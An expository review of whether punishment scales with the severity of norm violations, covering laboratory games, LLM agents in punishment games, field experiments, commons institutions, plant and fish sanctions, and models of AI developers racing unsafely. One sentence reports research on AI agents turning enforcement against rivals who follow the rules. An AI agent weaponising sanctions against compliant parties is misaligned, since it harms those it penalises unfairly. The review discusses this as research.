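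Each coin spent on punishment destroyed between one and four of the target's coins, but knowing this amount hardly improved the predictions. This seems to conflict with Nikiforakis and Normann's finding that weak punishment fails to sustain cooperation, but the two experiments measured different things. Stronger punishment may deter more free-riding but also destroy more money with each use, leaving earnings about the same. Alsobay and colleagues also acknowledge that their model may have fit chance patterns in the first wave.

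The experiments didn't vary the penalty schedule, since players decided for themselves how much to punish. The closest comparison is between games where players could contribute any amount and games where they had to contribute everything or nothing. The all-or-nothing games, like most evolutionary models, have only one possible violation. If cooperation depended heavily on scaling punishment to the violation, punishment should be consistently less effective at sustaining cooperation in those games.

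The effect of letting players choose any amount, rather than all or nothing, depended on other features of the game, especially where the money started. When it started in the common fund and players had to withdraw it, punishment became more effective if they could withdraw any amount and less effective if they had to take all or nothing. This is at most weak evidence against the need to scale punishment to the violation, because a player who can contribute half also has more ways to compromise or test the others' intentions.

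### Language-model agents

Researchers have recently begun running these games with AI language models in place of people. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, put seven copies of the same model into a game of 15 rounds. In every round, each copy chose between a group where members could reward and punish each other and a group where they couldn't. A member could spend one token to give another member one token as a reward or take three away as punishment.

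In an earlier experiment with the same basic design, people punished about 1.7 times for every reward, while all the models rewarded more often than they punished. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, about as much as the human players, but punished only about six times for every hundred rewards. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 5.4 tokens.

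Rewards in this game only move tokens from one member to another, whereas each token spent on punishment destroys four in total, so a group that already cooperates does better to avoid punishing. A model that understands deterrence could therefore still choose not to punish, though Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether the models do understand it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the comparison covers how often they punished, not whether they punished larger shortfalls more.

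Other agents can also turn enforcement against rivals who follow the rules. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) found that this was harder when penalties escalated with repeated misbehaviour rather than with its severity.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, measured whom the models punish. The game was again the four-player token game with ten rounds, and each punishment point cost the punisher one token and took three from the punished player. The players were versions of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A positive slope in the table means that models that contributed more received more punishment, the reverse of what the fit-the-crime condition requires.

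| Parameters | Slope, all rounds | Slope, first round | Change in final contribution when punishment is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.07 | 0.13 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 | 1.41 | −2.20 |
| 3 billion | −0.01 | 0.01 | −2.32 |
| 7 billion | 0.54 | −0.54 | −1.97 |
| 14 billion | 0.41 | 1.04 | −2.18 |
| 32 billion | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.51 |

High contributors received more punishment at three of the six model sizes. At two others, contribution and punishment were almost unrelated, and the largest model punished low contributors more, as people usually do. Teo calls the result unstable and says it needs replication, partly because it also changed when the prompt described punishment in different words.

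Revenge doesn't seem to explain the reversed pattern. Being punished in one round barely changed how likely a model was to punish in the next. Teo also argues that the pattern appears in the first round, before any model has a punishment to avenge. That is true of the 1.5-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models, but the 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors more in that round.

The program that read the models' answers recorded a zero whenever it couldn't find a number. If those failures were random, they would flatten the measured slopes but wouldn't turn a negative slope positive.

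Punishment slightly lowered final contributions at every model size, whereas in the human experiments it raised them by about 12 tokens. Even the largest model's contributions fell, although it punished low contributors more. If its punishment slope of −0.25 is measured in punishment points, a player who withheld a token gained 0.6 tokens but lost about 0.75 to punishment, so selfish players who noticed this would have contributed more. In the games without punishment, Teo found that models of every size failed to revise their contributions from round to round as people do, and a penalty has little effect on a player that doesn't adjust. All six models come from one family and are small by current standards, so these results are a poor guide to how frontier systems would punish or respond to punishment.

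## Punishment in daily life

Outside the laboratory, someone who objects to a stranger's behaviour usually has to say so in person, without the anonymity of most experiments and without knowing how the stranger will react. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach tested whether people still punish worse violations more under those conditions by having actors drop litter at the two largest railway stations in Cologne.

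### A cup or a bag

In May 2015, five pairs of assistants worked on the platforms between 9 am and 3 pm. In each pair, a woman littered while the other assistant stood a few metres away and recorded what happened. She chose a passenger standing alone, so that the passenger could not leave the reprimand to someone else. She then threw down either an empty coffee cup or a large paper bag of rubbish containing the same cup. The bag counted as the more severe violation because it made more mess and so did more harm to others.

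In half of the trials, the litterer reached into her shoulder bag 10 to 15 seconds later and dropped some books, as if by accident. A passenger who disapproved of the littering could then punish her by not helping to pick up the books. The researchers call this indirect punishment. Direct punishment meant expressing disapproval or asking her to pick up the litter.

| | Cup | Bag |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger reprimanded her (no books dropped) | 18.63% of 102 | 21.00% of 100 |
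| Passenger reprimanded her (books dropped) | 11.00% of 100 | 7.84% of 102 |
| Passenger reprimanded her (all trials) | 14.85% of 202 | 14.36% of 202 |
| Passenger helped with the books | 13.00% of 100 | 11.76% of 102 |

The differences between the cup and the bag are all small enough to be due to chance. Two assistants who didn't know the hypothesis rated how harsh each of the 59 reprimands was and found no clear difference between the two violations.

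Passengers seem to have withheld help as a punishment. In an earlier experiment at the same location, 42.9% of passengers helped a woman who hadn't littered. Littering therefore lowered the share who helped by about 30 percentage points, whether she dropped a cup or a bag. Passengers also reprimanded her about half as often when she dropped the books (9.41% against 19.80%). Some probably refused to help instead of speaking up, though the falling books may also have distracted people who were about to say something.

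These results would mean little if passengers thought the cup and the bag were equally bad, so the researchers ran two surveys at the stations. In the first, 510 people rated how much one of the two violations would bother them on a scale from 0 to 3. The average was 1.96 for the cup and 2.19 for the bag. In the second, 324 people compared the two directly. Overall, they found the bag more severe and more annoying, and thought it deserved a stronger reprimand.

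### Fear of retaliation

Many people in the first survey said the littering would bother them but they wouldn't confront the litterer. Among them, 53.7% of those asked about the cup and 67% of those asked about the bag gave fear of retaliation as the reason. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that someone who throws down a whole bag of rubbish seems to care less about other people, and so seems more likely to turn on a critic. If so, a worse violation would make bystanders both angrier and more afraid, and the two effects could roughly cancel out.

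This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The difference between 53.7% and 67% is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and it comes from what people said about an imagined encounter. The researchers also argue that punishing severe violations is riskier in the field, whereas in most laboratory experiments each additional unit of punishment costs the same as the last or less. That explanation doesn't fit Fehr and Gächter's first experiment, where later punishment points cost more than earlier ones and players still punished larger shortfalls more heavily. A rising cost flattens punishment only if it rises fast enough to offset the extra anger at larger violations.

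In their review *Social Sanctions in Response to Injunctive Norm Violations*, Douglas, Holley and colleagues note that harsher sanctions lead others to disapprove more of the person who imposes them. They also suggest that anger may make people underestimate the danger of a hostile response. If so, fear would restrain an angry bystander less than a calm survey respondent expects.

Passengers helped both litterers equally rarely, seemingly because they saw help as something a litterer either deserves or doesn't. Among respondents to the second survey who found the bag more annoying, 74.6% would have refused to help either woman and 21.8% would have helped both. Fear doesn't explain the equal rates, since nobody in the first survey said they would help in order to avoid retaliation.

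### What the experiment could have missed

In Fehr and Gächter's first experiment, people spent 2.25 times as much punishing large shortfalls as small ones. The researchers used this ratio to calculate how many passengers they needed before starting. In an earlier experiment at the Cologne stations, the relevant rate of reprimands for dropping a cup was about 26%. If the laboratory ratio held on the platform, about 58.5% of passengers would reprimand someone who dropped a bag. With 100 passengers for each violation, the experiment had a 99.8% chance of detecting a gap that large. The actual rate for the cup was lower, at 18.6%, but the experiment still had a 96% chance of detecting a 2.25-fold increase from that rate.

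The experiment gives strong evidence against an effect on the rate of reprimands as large as the laboratory ratio, but it can't rule out a smaller one. Using all 404 observations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about seven percentage points fewer reprimands for the bag than for the cup to about six points more. The true rate could therefore be 15% for the cup and 21% for the bag, which would be a substantial increase.

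The bag annoyed people only 11.7% more than the cup. If reprimands had risen in the same proportion, the rate would have gone from 18.6% to 20.8%, almost exactly as it did in the trials without books. That match is probably a coincidence, but the researchers would have needed roughly 5,000 passengers per violation for an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference.

Balafoutas and colleagues answer the objection that the two violations were too similar with data from Fehr and Gächter, who asked their players how angry they would be at someone who contributed 3 or 14 tokens less than the others. On a scale from 1 to 7, average anger was 4.77 for the smaller shortfall and 5.49 for the larger, an increase of 15%. So a similarly small increase in anger went with about three times as much punishment in the laboratory.

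The comparison is less close than it looks, because percentage increases depend on where a scale starts. If the laboratory scale had run from 0 to 6, starting at zero like the Cologne scale, the same answers would have been 19% apart, compared with 11.7% in Cologne. The reply still has some merit, because modest differences in reported anger can accompany large differences in punishment. The small gap in annoyance therefore doesn't explain away the result.

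A more serious problem is that the laboratory ratio describes how much players spent, while the main measure in Cologne was whether a passenger said anything. An angrier passenger might speak more sharply without being more likely to speak. Any difference in sharpness could appear only in the 59 reprimands, and the two assistants' initial ratings of these agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52).

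The results on helping have a different limitation. The cup reduced help by about 30 points, from 42.9% to 13%. Even if everyone had refused to help the woman with the bag, help would have fallen by only 42.9 points, about 1.4 times as much, so the bag could not have had 2.25 times the cup's effect.

The experiment also covers only one norm in one city, and every litterer was a woman. Passengers might have been more afraid of a man, especially one who had just thrown down a bag of rubbish.

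### Bystanders and victims

In an older French experiment, reported in *The Relationship Between Perceived Violation of Social Norms and Social Control*, Brauer and Chekroun (2005) staged five norm violations in front of 398 people and recorded any sign of disapproval, from an angry look to an insult. They described the same situations to 500 other people, who rated on a nine-point scale how far each behaviour went against society's norms and how much they would personally suffer from it.

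| Violation | How far it breaks norms | How much it affects me | People who reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taping a poster over a bus timetable | 7.22 | 4.02 | 26% |
| Cutting in line | 7.22 | 4.73 | 40% |
| Littering in the entrance hall of an apartment building | 7.42 | 6.62 | 79% |
| Littering in a park | 8.12 | 5.94 | 40% |
| Drawing graffiti in a shopping-centre elevator | 8.24 | 4.65 | 42% |

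People were no more likely to react to violations that others considered worse. How much a violation affected people personally predicted reactions much better, accounting for 71% of the variation between the five situations. But five situations are very few, and the result depends heavily on one of them, the entrance hall. Without it, the two worst violations drew slightly more reactions than the two mildest. All five violations also scored above 7 for breaking norms, so the experiment barely tested minor ones.

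In the questionnaires, by contrast, the worse people thought a violation was, the more likely they were to say they would react to it. They also overestimated how brave they would be. About 53% said they would make a polite comment, while fewer than 9% of the real bystanders made one.

Severity may matter more when the people who punish are also the victims. PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Stanley Milgram sent assistants to push into 129 queues around New York. People objected to a single intruder about half the time, often with just a dirty look, and to two intruders 91% of the time. Two intruders set everyone behind them back two places instead of one, so the larger violation did more harm to the people who could object.

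Harm can't be the whole explanation, though. In another version, Milgram placed accomplices in the queue directly behind the intruder, and they didn't object. With two accomplices there, people objected to only 5% of the intrusions, although those further back still lost a place. They may have felt that it was up to the people directly behind the intruder to object.

In a third setting, the harm stayed roughly the same while the rule varied. For *The Sanctioning Dilemma* (Przepiorka and Berger, 2016), an accomplice played music on a phone in open-plan train cars. Passengers objected in 45 of 90 cases. They objected no more often in silent cars, where music breaks an explicit rule, than in ordinary ones. This suggests that passengers respond more to the annoyance than to the rule. But passengers choose where to sit, so those in the two kinds of car may differ in how readily they complain.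 In both kinds, passengers objected more often when they had more to gain from stopping the music.

### When punishment changes form

Reprimands are only one way to punish people, and most of these experiments involve strangers who will never meet again. Friends and colleagues can gossip about an offender or stop spending time with them. Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, texted 257 people in the Netherlands a link to a survey every evening for two weeks. The survey covered behaviour they had experienced, seen or heard about that day and considered wrong. Participants reported 1,507 violations according to the abstract, or 1,468 according to the methods section, and said what they had felt like doing in response and what they had actually done.

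Participants gossiped about the offender in 44.1% of cases, confronted them in 35.4% and avoided them in 34.8%. When they thought the behaviour was more wrong, they gossiped about and avoided the offender more but confronted them less. The study's estimates imply that, from these average rates, one more point of wrongness on a five-point scale would raise gossip to about 50% and avoidance to about 41%, and lower confrontation to about 32%.

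Yet participants' desire to yell at or argue with the offender rose by about 0.37 points on a five-point scale with each additional point of wrongness. People apparently want to confront severe offenders more but do it less, as would be expected if fear of retaliation holds them back. In Cologne, the desire to confront and the fear of retaliation may have cancelled each other out.

Molho and colleagues didn't measure that fear directly, but they found that participants were less likely to confront an offender who had more power than they did, and more likely to gossip. However, they measured power by asking who had the most influence on what happened in the situation, and confronting an offender may itself make someone feel influential.

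Some of the shift towards gossip may also have arisen because participants weren't present at about a third of the violations. People can gossip about a violation they only heard about, but they can't intervene in it. If participants were absent more often from the worst violations, gossip would rise with severity even if nobody was afraid. The main analysis adjusted for participants' gender but not for whether they were present.

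Even so, the study suggests that counting reprimands can miss much of the punishment for severe violations. If ten people hear about a serious offence and avoid the offender, while only two do so for a minor one, the serious offence gets the larger total penalty even if nobody confronts either offender. That could deter people who depend on their reputation, but it is unlikely to deter someone who litters in front of a stranger on a platform, because the stranger doesn't know their name. The diaries also don't show how much the gossip and avoidance harmed the offenders.

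A later study, *What Motivates Direct and Indirect Punishment?* (Molho, Twardawski and Fan, 2022), varied the severity of an offence experimentally. Each of 308 people in the United Kingdom read one of four versions of a story about someone who behaved badly at a social gathering. The offence did either slight or severe damage, and either few or many guests would notice if the reader punished the offender. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to confront the offender or to punish them indirectly, through gossip and exclusion.

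More severe violations increased confrontation and indirect punishment by about the same amount. Confrontation rose from 2.04 to 2.65 and indirect punishment from 3.41 to 4.04. Participants preferred indirect punishment at both levels of severity. The researchers had expected only confrontation to increase, because it is easier to control how harshly one speaks than how far gossip spreads.

The study can't show whether an audience changes how people punish, because participants who were told that many guests would notice didn't expect their reaction to be any more visible than other participants did. It also measured only what people thought they would do, so it is compatible with the French questionnaires and with the diaries, in which the desire to confront offenders also rose with severity. Severity consistently affects what people want or expect to do, but its effect on whether they actually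 confront someone is much less clear.

### Do institutions fill the gap?

It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the comparison between the cup and the bag. *Double standards in facilitating norm violations* reports a more recent field experiment in similar surroundings, which tested how 801 travellers at three Dutch railway stations responded to attempted fare-dodging in 2022. The researchers varied the ethnic group of the person trying to travel without paying, but the listed variables don't include the severity of the violation.

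Balafoutas and colleagues conclude that bystanders who don't punish large violations more than small ones may not deter the large ones, which gives societies a reason to create courts, police and other formal institutions. These institutions would also protect individual punishers from the kind of revenge that undermined cooperation in Nikiforakis's laboratory groups.

But the experiment took place in a country that already has such institutions. Passengers may feel less need to confront someone over a bag of rubbish because they expect staff to deal with serious problems. In that case, institutions would be part of the reason bystanders don't scale their punishment to the violation, rather than a response to this behaviour.

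The experiment also didn't measure whether graded punishment would have reduced littering. The researchers describe local people as having strong norms of civic cooperation. If most passengers already use the bins, cooperation on the platforms lasts even though bystanders don't punish large violations more than small ones. Habit, conscience or official enforcement could be sustaining it. In that case, the fit-the-crime condition would either be wrong about this setting or apply only to the official penalties.

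A better test of the role of fear would give bystanders a safe way to punish. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a wider range of litter and, at some stations, let passengers report the litterer anonymously by phone. If fear of retaliation keeps people from punishing severe violations more than minor ones, anonymous reports should rise with the amount of litter even if reprimands don't.

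Testing the claim about institutions would require a different experiment. Groups in a public goods game could choose between punishing each other and paying for a central authority that imposes graded fines. Retaliation would be possible in only some groups. If Balafoutas and colleagues are right, those groups should choose the authority more often, and the authority should reduce large violations more than small ones.

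## Graded sanctions in shared resources and in nature

Farmers who share an irrigation canal face much the same problem as players in the token game, because each gains by taking water that others need. Some such groups have enforced their own rules for centuries. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) looked for what the long-lasting groups had in common and proposed eight design principles. The fifth is graduated sanctions. Other users, or officials who answer to them, are likely to give rule-breakers penalties that depend on "the seriousness and context of the offense".

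The principle describes institutions that survived. It doesn't imply that an institution with flat penalties would have collapsed, so it is weaker than the fit-the-crime condition. "Context" can also include much besides severity, such as whether the offender was desperate or had broken the rule before.

### Japanese villages and Spanish canals

In the Japanese villages that Ostrom describes, drawing on research by McKean, households cut fodder, thatch and timber on shared mountain land that was open only on set days. Most villages hired "detectives", who patrolled on horseback in pairs. A detective who caught an occasional offender could demand cash and sake and keep both. The village took the illegal harvest and the offender's tools and horses, and charged a fine to return the tools and horses. These fines ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on how serious the offence was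 and how readily the offender made amends. In the worst cases, villages could ostracise or banish offenders.

Taking back the harvest automatically scales the penalty with the violation, since someone who cut ten bundles loses ten. But it only puts the offender back where they started. If detectives caught one offence in four, an offender would keep three harvests for every one lost, so the other penalties for each offence caught would have to exceed the value of three harvests to make cutting unprofitable.

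The figures are better for the Spanish case, the irrigated area around Castellón, where farmers took water in turn. Officials' records of fines survive for 1443 and 1486, and they list 441 fines in the first year and 499 in the second. Guards brought about two thirds of the cases and other farmers brought the rest. The authorised fines were high, but offenders paid "a few pennies at the most". The amount depended on how serious the offence was and the state of the economy, and probably on what the offender could afford.

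Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 households each had some 25 opportunities a year to steal water. The roughly 200 recorded thefts therefore imply a theft rate of 0.8%. Even if the guards missed three out of four thefts, the true rate would be only about 3%.

Fines of a few pennies can't have achieved this alone. A farmer whose crop was dying had far more to gain from an extra turn of water, and at that rate of detection the average fine per theft would have been about a penny or less. The fines were probably well below the minimum needed to deter theft whenever water was scarce, which is when people most wanted to steal it. Farmers must have had other, stronger reasons to be honest. The next farmer in line was often nearby and could see them, and getting caught also meant humiliation and a worse reputation among neighbours. The fine may have been the smallest part of the penalty, and the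 books don't record whether the rest rose with the severity of the offence.

Farmers in the region also chose their own officials and set their own fines. In Tyran and Feld's laboratory experiment, players facing small fines likewise complied much more when they had voted for the fines.

### Why the first penalty is mild

Ostrom's explanation starts with people who will follow a rule as long as most others do. They need to know that others aren't taking advantage of them, but they don't need a threat large enough to outweigh every temptation. Being caught partly reassures them, because it suggests that a neighbour who tried the same thing would be caught too, and a small fine shows this as well as a large one.

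A large fine can also make people less willing to comply, because someone who usually follows the rule but breaks it in an emergency may resent a harsh penalty. The people deciding the penalty know they could be in the same position next year. Some violations are honest mistakes or disagreements about the rule. If every irrigator must send one person for one day to clean the canal, it isn't obvious whether a nine-year-old counts as a person, or whether four hours count as a day.

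A former detective told McKean about finding thirty people on a closed commons in the village of Hirano, including the heads of leading households. They were cutting poles to support their vegetables because they thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save the crop. The village still fined them, but had them donate to the school instead of handing over sake.

In some repeated-game models, one violation ends cooperation for good. Ostrom writes that these models fit none of the cases she had read about or seen. In the village of Yamanaka, for example, almost everyone took wood illegally during the depression of the 1930s, and almost everyone knew about it. The inspectors kept quiet because they sympathised and expected the problem to pass, and the commons survived.

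However, leniency depended on the stakes. During a severe drought in another village, Shiwa, a single broken dike could have ruined many farmers, and the guards were as tempted as anyone. To make this more dangerous violation harder to get away with, all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency was over.

### Seriousness and repetition

A penalty can rise because the offence is worse or because the offender has done it before. The Japanese villages used both criteria. Their written codes took past behaviour into account, and their fines reflected seriousness. In Castellón, there is evidence only that fines rose with seriousness. About two thirds of the people fined in a year appeared in the book only once, and 12% of the repeat offenders appeared more than five times, but Ostrom doesn't report whether repeat offenders paid more.

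Repeat offences help a group distinguish habitual thieves from people who normally comply. Suppose nine farmers in ten steal water only in an emergency, and each of them has a 10% chance of facing one in any season. The tenth farmer has a 50% chance of stealing in any season. Neither chance depends on what happened the season before. If the guards catch every thief, about 64% of those caught in a given season are farmers who steal only in emergencies, compared with about 26% of those caught two seasons in a row. A harsh penalty would therefore fall mostly on people who normally comply if it were imposed for a first offence, but mostly on habitual thieves if it were reserved for a second. Shimao and Nakamaru cite a similar argument from theoretical work on the economics of criminal penalties, in which the risk of convicting innocent people is one reason to punish repeat offenders more.

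Grading by repetition alone, however, encourages people to make their first violation a big one. Suppose the institution in the token game fines a player 2 tokens for a first shortfall of any size and 13 for each later one. A selfish player keeps all 20 tokens once, gains 12, pays the fine of 2, and contributes fully from then on. Keeping a single token would have brought the same fine and used up the lower rate for a first offence. A group that wants to forgive small slips therefore has to grade fines by seriousness as well.

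### What the reviews found

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management*, analysed 91 studies that explicitly or implicitly evaluated Ostrom's principles. They judged the principles "well supported empirically" but also reformulated them.

That is fairly good evidence for the principles as a set, but weaker evidence for graduated sanctions in particular. Users who write their own rules also tend to monitor each other and have a cheap way to settle disputes, and Ostrom argues that these features reinforce one another. If a community with all of them does well, it is hard to tell how much the sanctions contributed, let alone whether a flat penalty of similar strength would have done worse.

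Good compliance may also be the cause of mild penalties rather than their result. A village where people steal 1% of the time can fine them a few pennies and keep everyone on good terms, while a village where they steal 30% of the time may have to start confiscating horses. A researcher who compared the two would find mild first penalties alongside good compliance, even if the penalties had no effect. Yamanaka and Shiwa show villages adjusting enforcement to circumstances in this way. A list of features shared by institutions that lasted also doesn't show how many short-lived ones had graduated sanctions too.

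Historical records give the principle less support. Sources covering several centuries of commons in different countries suggest that commoners who governed themselves used fewer sanctions than other commoners, and reserved graduated ones mainly for immediate threats to the resource. On that evidence, graduated sanctions do not seem to be a general requirement for cooperation.

Better evidence would come from communities that changed only their penalty schedule, ideally for reasons unrelated to how well people were complying.

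### Peas, beans and their bacteria

With other species, researchers can at least set the size of the violation themselves. Peas, beans and soybeans house bacteria called rhizobia in root swellings called nodules. The bacteria fix nitrogen, meaning they turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant supplies them with carbon in return. A strain that fixes little nitrogen can still live on the plant's carbon and multiply. The plant limits this by sending less carbon to nodules that fix little nitrogen, which then stay small and hold fewer bacteria. Biologists call this a sanction, although the plant isn't consciously enforcing a rule.

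In an early all-or-nothing test, reported in *Host sanctions and the legume-rhizobium mutualism*, Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues replaced the air around soybean nodules with argon and oxygen. This left the rhizobia, the bacteria in the nodules, with no nitrogen to fix, and the plants penalised them. In *Measured sanctions*, Kiers, Rousseau and Denison (2006) tested whether the penalty depends on how much nitrogen the rhizobia withhold. They made rhizobia fix nitrogen at about 1%, 17%, 33%, 50% and 100% of their potential. Rhizobia that fixed more had higher fitness, which suggests that the penalty is harsher when rhizobia fix less.

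This is the closest thing in nature to a direct test of graded punishment, but a correlation between fixation and fitness can't show whether the penalty scales with the violation. The two would still rise together if a plant starved every nodule below 40% fixation equally and fed all the others fully.

The bacteria in this experiment also had nothing to gain by withholding nitrogen. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, point out that the bacterial enzyme that fixes nitrogen keeps using energy even without nitrogen, so rhizobia deprived of nitrogen may not be able to use that energy to reproduce. The manipulation varied the harm to the plant but not the violator's gain, which a deterrent has to exceed.

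Oono and colleagues used a strain that does gain from holding back, because it stores some of its carbon as a fatty reserve that can help it survive and reproduce. It fixes less nitrogen for the energy it uses than a mutant that can't make the reserve. When each strain occupied half of a bean plant's roots, the plants gave the less efficient strain smaller nodules, but its cells held more of the reserve. The experiment leaves open whether the sanction was large enough to make hoarding do the bacteria more harm than good, since that depends on whether nodule size or the reserve matters more to them.

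Fertiliser also affects sanctions, but the reported effects differ. In the soybeans, added nitrate made sanctions more severe, according to Kiers and colleagues. Oono and colleagues describe the same result as a proportional fall in the fitness of both good and bad rhizobia, which sounds more like the plant reducing its support for all its partners. In Oono and colleagues' own beans, nitrate removed the difference in nodule size, though it also reduced the less efficient strain's reserves. *Nitrogen fertilization nullifies host sanctions against non-fixing rhizobia* reports the effect in its title for another legume, *Lotus japonicus*.

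### The same shortfall, a different penalty

Pea plants seem to sanction a strain of bacteria depending on which other strains are available. In *Conditional sanctioning in a legume-Rhizobium mutualism*, Westhoek, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied a strain that fixes roughly half as much nitrogen as a good one. Peas sanctioned it when the good strain occupied other nodules on the same plant, but not when the alternative was worse. A strain that looks like a good investment in one context may be a poor one in another, according to the University of Oxford's *Pea plants make smart investment decisions that could help inform sustainable agriculture* (2021).

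Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, repeated the comparison with three closely related strains. The weaker two fix about 67% and 43% as much nitrogen as the best. The researchers grew peas with one strain or with two, and after 28 days measured the five largest nodules of each strain on each plant. The table compares each strain's nodules on plants with two strains to its nodules on plants that had only that strain.

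| Strain | Beside the 43% strain | Beside the 67% strain | Beside the 100% strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | – | Smaller | Smaller |
| 67% | No clear change | – | Smaller |
| 100% | No clear change | No clear change | – |

The weakest strain's nodules shrank about 40% more beside the best strain than beside the middle one. This is consistent with a graded response, but the margins of error are so wide that the two penalties could be equal.

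The sanction also depended on the share of weak nodules. Underwood and Poole mixed the best and weakest strains in ratios from 1:9 to 9:1. The more of a plant's nodules the weak strain occupied, the larger those nodules grew, until they were almost the size of the good ones. A plant that has mostly poor partners probably can't get enough nitrogen without them. Splitting the roots between two pots, with one strain in each, did not change the sanction, so the comparison must extend across the whole root system.

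If the severity of a violation means how much nitrogen the bacteria withhold, this pattern of punishment conflicts with the fit-the-crime condition, because a strain that withholds 57% of what the best strain provides may be punished heavily, slightly or not at all, depending on its neighbours. The pattern is closer to Andreoni and Gee's rule for the lowest contributor, under which a player's fine also depends on what everyone else did.

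Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026) report in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* that peas sanction whole nodules rather than single cells. A strain that fixes little nitrogen might therefore escape sanction by sharing a nodule with a better one, though research on some other legumes suggests that the host can penalise less effective bacteria even inside a shared nodule.

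### Punishment that saves the punisher money

People who punish a free-rider in the token game give up tokens, and much of the theory of punishment is about why anyone would do this. But a plant that sends less carbon to a poor nodule keeps that carbon, so natural selection can favour the sanction even if it never changes what the bacteria do. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, a study of a relative of alfalfa, describes such controls as saving the plant from exploitation.

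Saving resources can also produce graded sanctions. Suppose a plant divides 100 units of carbon between two nodules, and each returns nitrogen in proportion to its quality times the square root of the carbon it receives, so each extra unit of carbon brings in a little less nitrogen than the last. The plant gets the most nitrogen by giving each nodule carbon in proportion to the square of its quality. If one nodule is perfect, the other should get 50 units if it is also perfect, 31 if its quality is 67%, about 16 if its quality is 43%, and none if it fixes no nitrogen. The plant therefore cuts carbon more for worse partners, even though the calculation does not include deterrence.

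The same calculation shows why the penalty depends on the alternatives. The 43% nodule should get 29 units beside a 67% nodule, but 50 beside another 43% nodule. Real peas are more complicated. If the plant were simply dividing up a fixed budget, the best strain's nodules would have grown larger when the plant cut off their neighbours, but they didn't.

Underwood and Poole reject one possible explanation, in which the plant doesn't have to compare its nodules. A nodule that fixes more nitrogen burns more energy, and might draw in more carbon simply because it uses more. They find this inconsistent with earlier experiments, and add that such a system would also reward bacteria that burned energy on reproducing themselves.

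Balafoutas and colleagues apply the condition to people who lose by punishing, so plants are poor evidence for that version of it, whatever the mechanism. A graded response that benefits the plant overall could persist whether or not the grading keeps the bacteria cooperating. Some human punishers also gain by punishing. The Japanese detectives kept the sake, and in Castellón the accuser received a third of the fine and the official in charge received the rest.

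### Cleaner fish

Bluestreak cleaner wrasses are small reef fish that feed by picking parasites off larger fish, called clients. They prefer to eat the client's protective mucus, but a client bitten for its mucus usually swims away. When a male and a female clean together and the female bites, the male loses his meal too, and often chases her.

Researchers can imitate this with a plastic plate. The fish may eat as many fish flakes as they like, but if one touches the prawn, which they prefer, the experimenter takes the plate away. In an early experiment, described in Discover's *Cleaner fish punish cheats who offend their customers*, females ate less prawn after the male chased them, which left more food for him. Chasing takes effort, so here punishment does seem to be worthwhile for the male only if it changes the female's behaviour.

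In *Male cleaner wrasses adjust punishment of female partners according to the stakes*, Raihani, Grutter and colleagues (2012) tested whether a male's punishment of a female depends on what he loses. According to Discover's *The Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, each plate carried two pieces of prawn and either four or eight flakes. Males chased females for longer when they lost the plate with eight flakes, and females punished more harshly were less likely to take prawn from a second plate.

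The female's action and the prawn were the same in both cases and only the male's loss differed, so he was scaling the punishment to the harm. If punishment served only to deter, it might instead be milder for the larger plate, because the female also gives up more flakes when that plate disappears and so has less to gain by cheating.

Males also punished females more severely when the two were close in size, as Practical Fishkeeping's *Male Cleaners punish cheating females according to size* reports. Female wrasses can turn into males if they grow large enough, so a female nearly as big as her partner may soon become a rival. The punishment may therefore serve partly to keep her from eating enough to grow, in which case its severity depends on her size relative to his as well as on what she did.

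The link between harsher chases and better behaviour is hard to interpret, because the males decided whom to chase and for how long. *Punishment*, a review of what punishment is for, raises a similar problem with laboratory games, where people who contribute more after being punished may just be following the rest of the group. It is also unclear what the males react to. In the experiments in *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see*, how much males punished didn't depend on whether they could see the female, and in one experiment they punished more when she chose to feed behind an opaque barrier. They may be responding to how the female behaves afterwards.

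## Models of competing AI developers

An AI company that skips safety work saves money and may reach the market before a more careful rival. If the risk is high enough, all the companies would be better off doing the work, but each is still tempted to skip it. There is little data on such races, so researchers study them mostly with models.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that several later studies have adapted. In each round, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development. With the usual values, safe development costs 1 and moves a company forward by one step, while unsafe development costs nothing and moves it 1.5 steps. The companies also share an income of 4 from their current products, in proportion to their speed. After costs, two safe companies earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns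 2.4 and its safe rival earns 0.6.

The first company to complete the final step wins a large prize, and companies that finish together share it. But unsafe development can end in a disaster that wipes out everything the company has earned. The risk is proportional to the share of rounds in which the company was unsafe. An unsafe company may also be found out in any round, and it then earns nothing for that round. Companies tend to copy strategies that earn more, as in other evolutionary models.

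### Three levels of risk

In a short race, the prize is worth far more than the income along the way. Two unsafe companies finish in two thirds of the time that two safe ones take, so they earn prize money 1.5 times as fast. This makes up for the danger as long as the risk of disaster is below one third.

An unsafe company racing a safe one takes the whole prize. If a company is equally likely to face either kind of rival, unsafe development earns prize money 4.5 times as fast as safe development, before allowing for disasters. Safe development therefore spreads only when the risk of disaster is above about 78%.

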